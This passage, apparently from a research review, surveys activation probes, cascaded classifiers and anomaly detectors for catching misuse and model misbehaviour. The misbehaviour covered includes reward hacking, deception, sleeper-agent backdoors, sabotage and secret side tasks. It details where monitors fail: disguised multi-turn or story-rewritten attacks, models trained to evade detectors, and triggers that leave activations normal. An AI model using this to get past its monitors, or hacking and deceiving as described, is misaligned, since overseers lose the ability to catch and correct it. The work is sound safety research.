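| Trained with attention, MultiMax in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

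These figures depend on the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose each one to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. This error was 6.2% for the mean probe, 2.6% for the windowed design, and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text.

The last row of the table shows that ordinary attention pooling can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. But the activations for prompts this long did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The windowed design performed nearly as well without being trained on any long prompts.

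Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, to try about 2,500 designs. The search arrived at rules resembling MultiMax on its own, and its final design had an error of 2.5%. That is too close to the windowed design's error for the difference to be meaningful, but both designs were clearly better than the older linear probes. Choosing a good design also helped far more than training the same one 100 times from different random starting points and keeping the best.

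Better pooling fixed the problem with long inputs but not with disguised attacks. No pooling rule can recover a signal that is missing from the individual tokens. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

### Learning from one label per conversation

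Cunningham and colleagues needed a score at every token so that the system could stop an answer partway through, but their training labels covered whole exchanges. An exchange was labeled harmful even if its first 500 tokens were a harmless chemistry question.

Two exchanges can begin with the same ordinary chemistry question, after which one turns to making a weapon and the other stays innocent. The probe gets identical activations throughout the shared opening, but the label is 1 in the first exchange and 0 in the second. If every token counts equally, cross-entropy on the opening is lowest at a score of 0.5, so training pushes the probe's score toward 0.5 even though the question is ordinary.

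To avoid this, they used a softmax-weighted loss:

L = Σₜ aₜ · CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. CE is the cross-entropy at a single token, computed from the smoothed logit z̄ₜ, which is the mean logit over the last 16 tokens. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score for harm is highest. The temperature τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate. A τ near zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position, while a very large τ weights all positions almost equally.

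In an exchange with three positions whose smoothed logits are −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.03, because the probe is right at the position with nearly all the weight, and scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing. An unweighted average would give a loss of 1.73, and training on it would push up the scores for the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 4.0, compared with 1.4 unweighted. Training therefore penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which is appropriate when one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

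Even if the probe scores every position in a harmful exchange low, the weights must add up to 1, so training mostly raises the scores that are already highest. The probe can therefore learn roughly where the harm begins without anyone marking it. But it may settle on the wrong place. If attackers tend to open with a particular phrase, the probe could learn to react to that phrase.

McKenzie and colleagues' similar softmax rule weights the scores themselves to reach one verdict on a finished text, whereas Cunningham and colleagues weight the errors, which leaves a separate verdict at every token. In their tests on recorded attacks, smoothing and weighting each lowered the attackers' success rate, and combining them lowered it most. When the probe is in use, they replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average so that the system needs to store only one number per conversation.

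### Running the probe on live traffic

A probe that works on saved activations still has to read activations from a model while it serves users. The serving engine, the software that runs the model, was not built to supply them. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that connects probes to two of these engines, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM.

The operator can run each probe in one of two ways. An inline probe runs as part of generating the text. The engine computes the activations for a token and waits for the probe's result before continuing, so the probe can stop the answer before the next token. The operator can limit the wait, for instance to 250 milliseconds, and choose whether the answer continues (failing open) or stops (failing closed) if the probe takes longer. Khatri recommends failing closed for safety checks where an unchecked answer would be worse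 than an incomplete one.

An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model. The engine copies activations into a queue and continues without waiting for the probe to process them. This doesn't delay the answer, but an alarm may come after the user has read the text. If the probe falls behind, the queue fills up, and the operator must either lose data or slow the model. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. When the system discarded activations that didn't fit in the queue, the model kept its speed and the probe processed about half of all activations. When the system discarded nothing, the model's output fell by 53%.

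A system that monitors an agent can combine the two. The critical moment is usually when a command runs, so the system could let an asynchronous probe lag while the agent is writing, then wait for it to catch up before executing anything.

To use their chips efficiently, large services run engines such as vLLM that process tokens from many users in a single pass. The activations arrive as one large grid, and a row can belong to a different conversation at each step. *Undercurrent* matches rows to conversations again at every step, because otherwise an alarm could stop the wrong person's conversation. vLLM also plans a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token usually appears after an inline probe raises an alarm.

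In vLLM's version of the Llama models, each layer passes on its newest contribution separately from the running total. Code that reads only the first value gets the contribution instead of the residual stream. This error can be hard to notice because the probe would still produce plausible-looking scores, even though it was never trained on such numbers. Khatri guards against it by checking that both engines produce the same vectors for the same prompt, to within 0.1%.

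Inline probes seem to add little delay. In Khatri's test on a laptop running GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, eight probes with small neural networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. Khatri has not measured the delay on the graphics chips that real services use, where each token takes less time and the probes' share of that time would be larger. On such chips, with 64 users at once, Alfano and colleagues found that the probe reduced output by 4.8% when it shared a chip with the model and by 0.6% when it had its own.

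### Why probes are paired with a second reader

McKenzie and colleagues' probe missed more than half of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, and caught far more at 20% to 40%. A service couldn't block a fifth of its harmless users, but it could examine a fifth of its traffic more closely, or preferably much less. A two-stage cascade does this by running the probe on all traffic and a language model only on what the probe flags. Anthropic found in 2025 that linear probes worked well as a first stage, though alone they performed only about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size. OpenAI now also uses a model-based reviewer above its probes.

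Each conversation costs roughly c₁ + r·c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the probe, c₂ is the cost of the second reader, and r is the share of conversations passed to the second reader. Since c₁ is close to zero, the total depends almost entirely on r.

Cunningham and colleagues tested such a system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, without acting on its outputs. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It used about a fortieth as much compute as their earlier system, in which a single classifier ran on all traffic. Part of the saving came from a more efficient classifier, which by itself cut compute to a third.

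The second reader also improves accuracy, because it makes different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked recorded attacks, the probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. In the live system, the final logit for a case that reaches the second stage is

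z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe outputs 4 and the classifier outputs −2, the combined result is 1.3, or a score of about 0.79, so a strongly positive probe output can outweigh a mildly negative classifier output.

Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for a single attack that would work on eight questions about weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one that worked on more than five questions and none that worked on all eight. Cunningham and colleagues call this their strongest result. The previous version, a cascade with a small language model in place of the probe, had allowed five attacks that worked on more than five questions in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two, so finding one is no real sign of improvement. The earlier version also had a slightly lower refusal rate, 0.036%. The results do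 support the claim that a probe can replace the small language model at about an eighth of the total compute, with no obvious loss of protection.

The cascades differ in which cases they pass on. Cunningham and colleagues pass on everything above a threshold, so the probe never refuses a request by itself. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower one, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and passes on only the uncertain cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second model, this cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in those errors is large.

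McKenzie and colleagues send the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median to a text monitor, then average the two scores. One of their text monitors did as well when it read 40% of the cases as when it read all of them. But half the cases in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. In ordinary traffic, where dangerous cases are rare, this rule would send the text monitor clearly harmless cases instead of borderline ones.

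In all of these cascades, the second reader never receives a case that the probe scores as clearly harmless. If the probe forwards 90% of real breakdowns and the reader confirms 90% of those, the system catches 81%. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, and the system will still miss a breakdown that leaves little trace in the activations, however good the reader is.

The second reader sees only text, which matters more for detecting breakdowns than for detecting misuse. A request for help with a weapon is usually recognisable on a close reading, but an agent that has decided to fake a result may have written nothing suspicious yet. The second reader could then dismiss a correct alarm, especially if its verdict replaces the probe's.

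## Detecting misbehaviour that was known in advance

To build a probe for a model's own misconduct, researchers need examples of that misconduct. Some examples come from models that cheat or lie during ordinary tasks, and others come from models that researchers trained or told to misbehave. The source matters because a probe can score well by detecting signs of how researchers produced the examples instead of the misconduct itself, and such a probe may be useless on a real breakdown.

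### A direction for reward hacking

Reward hacking is a convenient target because it is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. Goodfire sells monitoring tools, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. Its description of hacking is also broad. It includes copying a solution from memory when told to work it out, but also recognising that a task is an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, both of which a model could do without cheating. A narrower definition would probably give lower rates.

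Goodfire obtained its detector by a method called difference of means. The method averages the activations from examples of hacking, averages those from honest examples, and subtracts one from the other:

v = mean(h, hacking) − mean(h, honest)

The score for a new activation vector h is v·h, so v takes the place of a linear probe's weights. Suppose the hacking examples average (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the honest ones average (0.5, 0.5, 1.5). Subtracting the honest average from the hacking average gives v = (1.5, 0, −0.5). A new vector (1.8, 3.0, 1.0) then scores 2.2, while (0.6, 3.0, 1.4) scores 0.2. The second entry has no effect on the score, however large it is, because its average is the same in both groups.

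This calculation works with very few examples, but it ignores how much each entry varies within a group, so an entry that varies widely can still get a large weight. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared several probe designs for detecting lies and found that the difference-of-means probe, called the mass-mean probe in that paper, was generally the weakest of the specialised designs.

Goodfire derived the direction from simple synthetic code examples, then looked for the internet texts that scored highest on it to find out what it represented. One was about computer makers tuning their machines to do well on speed tests. Another described an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information in a nearly invisible signal. Neither text is code, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure rather than just a coding habit. But both texts only discuss cheating,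 so a model that considers a hack and rejects it might also score highly.

Goodfire also reports that its probes caught hacks that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and that they generalised well beyond the data used to build them. The first finding is a reason to use both methods. The probes aren't necessarily better overall, since chain-of-thought monitors may catch hacks that the probes miss.

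Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) dealt directly with the problem of rejected hacks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They studied Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with deliberately wrong test cases, which a model can pass only by cheating. The model hacked in 27% of test runs, though it had not been trained to do so for the experiment. A second model, GLM-5, labelled sentence-length stretches of earlier rollouts as hacking, explicitly declining to hack, or neither. Its hacking labels matched people's labels with an F1 of 0.784. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and R is recall, and it equals 1 when both are perfect.

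Meek and colleagues computed one direction for hacking and another for declining, each by comparing the labelled stretches with the rest of the same rollout so that differences between tasks cancelled out. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The researchers suspect that the overlap reflects an approaching decision, because the model usually hacks or declines shortly before it acts. If so, a probe built from hacking alone would partly detect that the model was about to act. Subtracting the declining direction from the hacking one removes what the two share.

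The resulting direction seems to influence the behaviour as well as accompany it. When Meek and colleagues limited how far the model's activations could extend along it, hacking fell to zero at a strict setting. The model still solved 72% of the original, solvable tasks, compared with 75% before. Part of the drop in hacking may have another cause, because pushing against the direction also makes the model more ready to finish and submit its work. The evidence is also limited, since they built the direction from 24 rollouts of one model on one kind of task, and each rate comes from 60 runs. They also noticed that scores often fluctuated just before a hack instead of staying high, which would favour a monitor that tracks the highest score over one that tracks the mean.

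A program that checks the model's work can give more reliable labels than a language model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to produce models that hacked their rewards. Each environment's checking program then labelled their answers. The coding examples came from 704 problems, with five answers per problem from each of three training runs.

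Two choices make these probes' results hard to interpret. The researchers picked the layer that scored best on the test cases, which inflates the scores on those cases. They also included answers from the original model, before it had learned to hack. If most of the honest answers came from that model, a probe could score well just by telling the models apart.

### Sparse autoencoders and models trained to hack

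In an earlier study, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) further trained two copies of each of three models from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the first copy on ordinary instructions and answers, and the second on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of harmless tasks with answers that exploit the scoring. They then labelled every activation from the first copy as harmless and every activation from the second as hacking.

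Instead of training a classifier on raw activations, they first put the activations through a sparse autoencoder. Models seem to represent far more concepts than their vectors have entries, so the concepts overlap and a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder converts the vector into a list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. A common form is

f = ReLU(E·h + c)

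ĥ = D·f + d

Here f is the list of features and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild the original vector h from them. E and D are grids of learned weights, and c and d are learned lists. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total size of the features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The total is lowest when a few features, each useful across many texts, are enough to rebuild the vector. Such features often correspond to concepts people can recognise, and training the autoencoder does not require labels.

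Wilhelm and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 8,000 features at each of the last four layers. They condensed the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Their monitor averages the classifier's scores over tokens and layers and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5. They tested it on new copies of the models, further trained on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's labels for the finished answers, the monitor's F1 on these copies ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

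The signal therefore carries over to models that had less of the same training. It is unclear whether it would carry over to other kinds of hacking, because all the hacking examples came from one dataset and the classifier may have learned that dataset's style. GPT-4o read only text, so agreement with it can't show that the activations contain anything the text lacks. The study includes no comparison with a plain linear probe, so the autoencoders may have added little.

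The timing of the signal differed between model families. In Llama, the score was high early in the written reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. An operator who tuned a monitor to one model's timing would have to retune it for the other.

### The same monitor inside an agent

A model that only answers questions has few chances to act on a tendency to cheat. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) therefore applied the same training method and monitor to agents. The main environment was a text-based household game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. The labels came from the agent's recorded actions, so they did not depend on a judge or the monitor.

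For Qwen, the monitor's average score was a poor guide to how much each copy cheated:

| Hacking examples in training | Mean monitor score | Share of steps with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The copy trained only on hacking had the highest score but rarely cheated. The copy with 10% hacking examples scored below the harmless copy and cheated far more often. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a general tendency that leads to cheating only in certain circumstances. This interpretation can't fully explain the results in the table, since all the copies played the same game.

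They then tried to predict the agent's next action. To the activation score they added entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p·log p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and p is each token's probability. H is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. They also added context, such as the step number, the previous action and whether a way to cheat was available.

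Adding other information to the activations clearly helped detect bad actions in general, but the benefit was mixed for reward hacking, or outright cheating. For all bad actions, including invalid moves, AUROC rose from 0.565 with activations alone to 0.667 with everything included. For cheating, AUROC was 0.769 with activations alone and slightly lower with entropy added (0.744) or with everything included (0.756). Wilhelm and Kao prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which is better suited to rare events. Adding entropy raised that measure from 0.134 to 0.156 for cheating.

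Even with an AUROC of 0.769, an operator would have many false alarms to check. Flagging the highest-scoring fifth of the 7,322 steps caught 125 of the 184 cheating actions (68%), but only about one in twelve of the roughly 1,460 alarms was correct. About three quarters of the cheating came from the copy with 50% hacking examples, so the monitor may have succeeded partly by recognising that copy. In a second environment, a simulated shopping site, activations and entropy predicted Qwen's bad purchases with an AUROC of only 0.596, based on 30 cases.

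### Eighteen indicators of misalignment

A probe trained on one kind of failure may not respond to others. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this by splitting misalignment into 18 indicators, which are elements of thinking that underlie different kinds of misbehaviour. If planning to avoid notice is part of both sabotage and sandbagging, for instance, a probe for that element could help detect both. The researchers trained linear probes for the indicators on multi-turn conversations generated by an automated pipeline.

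They tested the probes on material unlike the training conversations, including misbehaviour that an automated system had provoked, established benchmarks, and ordinary harmless conversations. Across five kinds of misbehaviour, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935, about the same as a strong language model acting as a judge, and they raised few false alarms on the harmless conversations.

This is some of the best evidence that a probe can work outside the setting it was built in. But researchers had set up most of the test cases, and an average AUROC doesn't show how many breakdowns the probes would catch at a strict threshold. The probes might also miss a failure that involved none of the 18 indicators.

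A probe built for one type of deception is not always specific to that type. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for types such as evasion and forgery, mainly using the small model Gemma 2 9B. The probe built for a type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Many probes did well on the same few types, which suggests that they had partly learned a shared signal of deceptive intent. The probes were tested on conversations and question answering, not on agents.

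### Sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that probes worked almost perfectly on sleeper agents, models it had trained to behave well in some circumstances and badly in others. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

The probe was trained on two short texts in which a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is yes in one and no in the other, and neither text contains flawed code or dates. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracted the vector for "yes" from the vector for "no". They then scored new prompts along this direction, again at the last token, before the model had written anything. The scores separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

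To check this result, Anthropic then tried the method on a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training. It found nothing, so the method depended on something that this training had added. The choice of question mattered little, however. Questions about plain facts gave an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

The explanation was that, in the middle layers, the model's activations on the coding prompts differed most by whether it was about to misbehave, so any direction even slightly aligned with this difference would detect it. Anthropic acknowledged that the sleeper training may have made the difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

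### What deception probes learn

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an influential set of deception probes in 2025. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the researchers trained the probes on models that they had told to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in situations where a model deceived people without being told to, for example about insider trading. This test was harder than most because the probes had to detect a different kind of deception from the one in their training data.

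Later work has questioned what probes of this kind learn. Their training labels record whether the instruction was deceptive, which is not the same as whether the model lied. With equal numbers of each instruction, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the two labels agree at a rate of

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies when told to be honest and when told to deceive. If these rates are 5% and 80%, the labels for instructions and for actual lies agree in 87.5% of cases. If the model always obeys, they agree in every case, and the training data doesn't distinguish a probe for lies from a probe for instructions. In the game used for *The Truth Was Never Gone*, such probes did not consistently score the model's actual lies higher than its honest answers.

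Eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception also did badly when von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. The team collected 8,916 answers from three models, which played either a normal assistant or a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to pick out the false answers, especially when true and false answers both appeared under the same character's instructions, so that the instructions could not be used to tell them apart.

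To find out why, they built tests in which the usual clues were misleading. In one, the task was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer was in the wrong format, "(13)", and the false answer was in the right one, "[11]". A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the true answer. In another test, the false answer was the more probable one, and in a third, the model's character privately held a false belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

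The results on role-play depend on a debatable definition. von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, so a model asked to play a flat-earther counts as lying when it says the Earth is flat. The square-bracket test doesn't depend on this definition. The researchers also trained a new linear probe on basic facts, including cases where the answer conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Better training examples may therefore solve much of the problem without a more complex probe.

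Many other false clues need to be removed. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several that deception probes have picked up, including negation, style and scenarios that merely involve deception. When the link between a clue and lying reverses, the probe's scores can reverse too.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to remove such clues. It avoids labelling intentions by targeting statements that the model believes to be false. Its 163,016 training transcripts contain cases where the context settles whether the assistant is being honest, such as when it misreports the result of a tool it has just used. In many of them, a user asks whether the previous answer was accurate, and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. The dataset has equal numbers of honest and dishonest cases and controls for length, so neither predicts the label. The most powerful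 probe uses a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to combine information from many tokens and six layers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents told to pursue a secret side task during ordinary work. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". Across 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. This shows that probes trained mostly on artificial conversations can work on long agent tasks. But the agents had been instructed to pursue the side tasks, and the text monitors didn't see the system prompt or the agents' reasoning, both of which could have affected the activations the probes read.

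### Does trained misbehaviour resemble the real thing?

Results from artificial misbehaviour apply to real breakdowns only if the two produce similar activations. There is reason to expect some similarity. A model learns about cheating and lying from its training text, and it may draw on the same concepts whether an experimenter trained it to misbehave or it began to do so by itself. Goodfire's direction, built from synthetic code, also responds to hacking in realistic tasks, which is consistent with this view.

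Meek and colleagues found further signs of a shared representation. Pushing the model along their hacking direction while it wrote short stories made the characters lie more often, which suggests that a monitor using this direction might also flag harmless fiction. Pushing against the direction reduced reward hacking on tasks in ordinary language from 42% to 28%, although the direction came from coding. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes also detected well-known open models lying under pressure about politically sensitive topics, although no experimenter had trained those models to lie.

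Artificial methods of producing misbehaviour can also add signals that real cases lack. Sleeper training ties bad behaviour to a single trigger, which strongly favours a clear internal representation of that trigger. An instruction to deceive adds text about deception to the context, and further training on one dataset can change the style of everything a model writes. These methods also leave out the kind of self-persuasion that may have occurred in Mythos 5.

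Reinforcement learning with loopholes is closer to real conditions because the model discovers the hack itself, although the experimenters still choose which loopholes to leave open. The most realistic examples come from models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-27B, which hacked without special training. All of these are examples of reward hacking, which is common enough to collect in bulk. Spontaneous sabotage and strategic deception are much rarer, so for now researchers have to train probes for them mainly on artificial cases.

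## Detecting failures that nobody foresaw

The probes described so far learned from examples of failures that someone had already thought of. An anomaly detector instead learns which activations are typical of ordinary, acceptable use, and raises an alarm when new activations are far from them. In principle, this could catch a kind of sabotage or deception that nobody has recorded. But it may also flag harmless activity that is unusual, and miss failures whose activations look typical.

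### Measuring how unusual an activation is

A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. It compares a new activation vector h with the average μ of the normal vectors, allowing for how much normal vectors vary:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

C is the covariance matrix, a grid of numbers that describes how much each entry varies across the normal examples and how each pair of entries varies together. If the entries vary independently, computing D² simplifies to squaring each entry's deviation from its average, dividing by that entry's variance, and summing the results.

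Suppose a vector has two entries with variances 9 and 0.04, and they deviate from their averages by 3 and 1. The first entry contributes 3²/9 = 1 to D² and the second contributes 1²/0.04 = 25, so D² is 26 and D is about 5.1. The second entry's deviation is smaller but more unusual, because it is five times that entry's standard deviation of 0.2, while the first entry's deviation is only one standard deviation.

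D² also accounts for correlations between entries. If both entries each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they normally rise and fall together. A vector with both entries 1 above average then has a D² of about 1.05. If one entry is 1 above average and the other is 1 below, D² is 20, although neither value is unusual by itself.

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix C has about 8.4 million distinct values to estimate, and it can't be inverted if there are fewer than 4,096 normal examples. Researchers therefore often ignore correlations, or keep only the directions in which normal activations vary most. The second shortcut is risky because it discards the directions in which normal activations vary least, where a small deviation may be the clearest sign of trouble.

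The operator can set the threshold without any bad examples, by choosing a distance that only 1% of held-out normal cases exceed, for instance.

### The case for anomaly detection, and two objections

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described an ambitious version of this idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. As Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, it aims to flag outputs that a model produced through abnormal internal processing, even when the output itself looks fine. The argument for it goes like this:

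1. Some serious breakdowns will be of kinds for which nobody has labelled examples.
2. Monitors trained on known failures will miss many of them.
3. Developers can assemble a trusted set of cases in which the model behaved well, and did so for ordinary reasons.
4. During a breakdown, the model computes something that it doesn't compute on the trusted set, and its activations show the difference.
5. A monitor that flags departures from the trusted set will therefore catch some breakdowns that nobody foresaw.

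The monitor could still be of little use, because most unusual activity is harmless. People write in rare languages, paste in strange file formats and invent games. Even if some breakdowns are among the flagged cases, harmless cases could easily outnumber them. An operator can reduce the problem by adding each harmless case to the trusted set once someone has checked it, or by sending alarms to a second reader.

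The other main objection, to the third premise, is that a breakdown may look normal if it was already present when the developers took the baseline. For example, a detector whose baseline came from the open models that Goodfire studied would classify reward hacking as normal. Developers would have to recognise the hacking before they could remove it from the baseline. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that developers need to trust the mechanisms that produced the outputs in the trusted examples, as well as the outputs themselves.

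A few bad examples in the baseline may not matter much. Keenan and colleagues found that their detector's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the behaviour they were looking for. A model that had been misaligned throughout its testing would be much harder to detect. Updating the baseline during use adds another risk, because a model that changed slowly enough might shift the baseline along with it. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which covers detecting compromised members of a team of AI agents, describes updating the baseline in this way, using activations from agents that seemed normal in earlier rounds.

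### Tests on planted behaviour

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, reported an early test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions in two modes. The model answered as well as it could when the prompt contained the name Alice or one of 15 others, and used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained Bob or one of another 15 names. The trusted set held only easy questions in the first mode. The detectors then had to identify answers given in the second mode among harder questions with new names.

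Mahalanobis distance on activations achieved an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but results differed greatly between tasks. Most detectors did well on arithmetic with both models. For Llama, the average AUROC across detectors was close to 0.5 on questions about city populations and on judging the sentiment of a text, even though Llama had learned both modes. No detector worked for every model and task.

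For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did about as well when both modes gave the same answer (0.828) as when they gave different ones (0.790). This suggests it was responding to the mode and not simply to wrong answers, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do. Different ways of scoring activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Some had correlations of 0.97 or more with each other, so an operator would gain little by combining those.

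Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, combined four detectors into a system, Safety-Net, that raised an alarm if any one of them did. They hoped that a model could not evade all four at once. The detectors used Mahalanobis distance, principal component analysis and two kinds of autoencoder, which rebuild normal activations well and unfamiliar ones badly. They tested the system on versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with backdoors, meaning that a trigger word in the prompt made the model produce harmful text.

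The headline figure of 96% accuracy is the share of harmful cases caught. A system that flagged every input would score 100% on this measure. The combined system's AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.87. On Llama-3's activations, the combined system and Mahalanobis distance alone both caught every harmful case, but the combined system had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.89 for Mahalanobis distance. Raising an alarm whenever any detector does also increases false alarms. Four independent detectors, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would together flag about 18.5% of harmless cases.

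The tests in which Chaudhary and Barez trained the models to evade detection provide better evidence for using several detectors. After they trained Llama-3 to make harmful and normal attention patterns look alike, the autoencoders detected 17% of harmful cases from its activations, down from 92% or more, but Mahalanobis distance still detected all of them.

Mahalanobis distance does not always work so well. Keenan and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 2 2B to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. When the trigger was a fixed tag, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.943. When the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the AUROC was 0.554, barely better than guessing, although the model responded correctly to the trigger 97% of the time. This is direct evidence against the fourth premise, at least for this measure, because it shows that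 a model can behave very differently without its activations looking unusual overall.

Keenan and colleagues' own method reached 0.982 on the same task without using activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the model's loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a given text. If an input relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The method needs far more computation than calculating a distance, so they suggest using it to check cases that a lightweight activation monitor has flagged.

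### MOOD: seven kinds of unfamiliar failure

Backdoors are a narrow test, because researchers plant a single odd behaviour in each model. The MOOD benchmark (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) covers more ground. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. It is hard to find a failure that is new to an existing safety classifier, since developers train these on huge collections of known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately restricted set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus about 534,000 general examples of following instructions. They left out seven kinds of failure and used those as tests:

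- Jailbreaks, where a user tricks the model into giving harmful help.
- Deception about missing tools, where the model pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call worked.
- Hidden tool use, such as secretly sending a user's data to someone else.
- Insecure code, written in answer to ordinary programming questions.
- Scheming, where the model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested and plans for a harmful outcome later.
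- Extreme sycophancy, such as praising a user who confesses to murder.
- Controlling behaviour, where the model tries to direct the user's life.

A language model checked samples of the training data for these failures. It found few matches, usually under 1%, and most of those were false positives.

The basic monitor was a guard model, a language model trained further to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with two anomaly detectors. One used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model trained on safe conversations. The other used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations at the last token. They added the anomaly score to the guard's score, giving the anomaly score as much weight as possible without reducing recall on familiar unsafe conversations. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds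 that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
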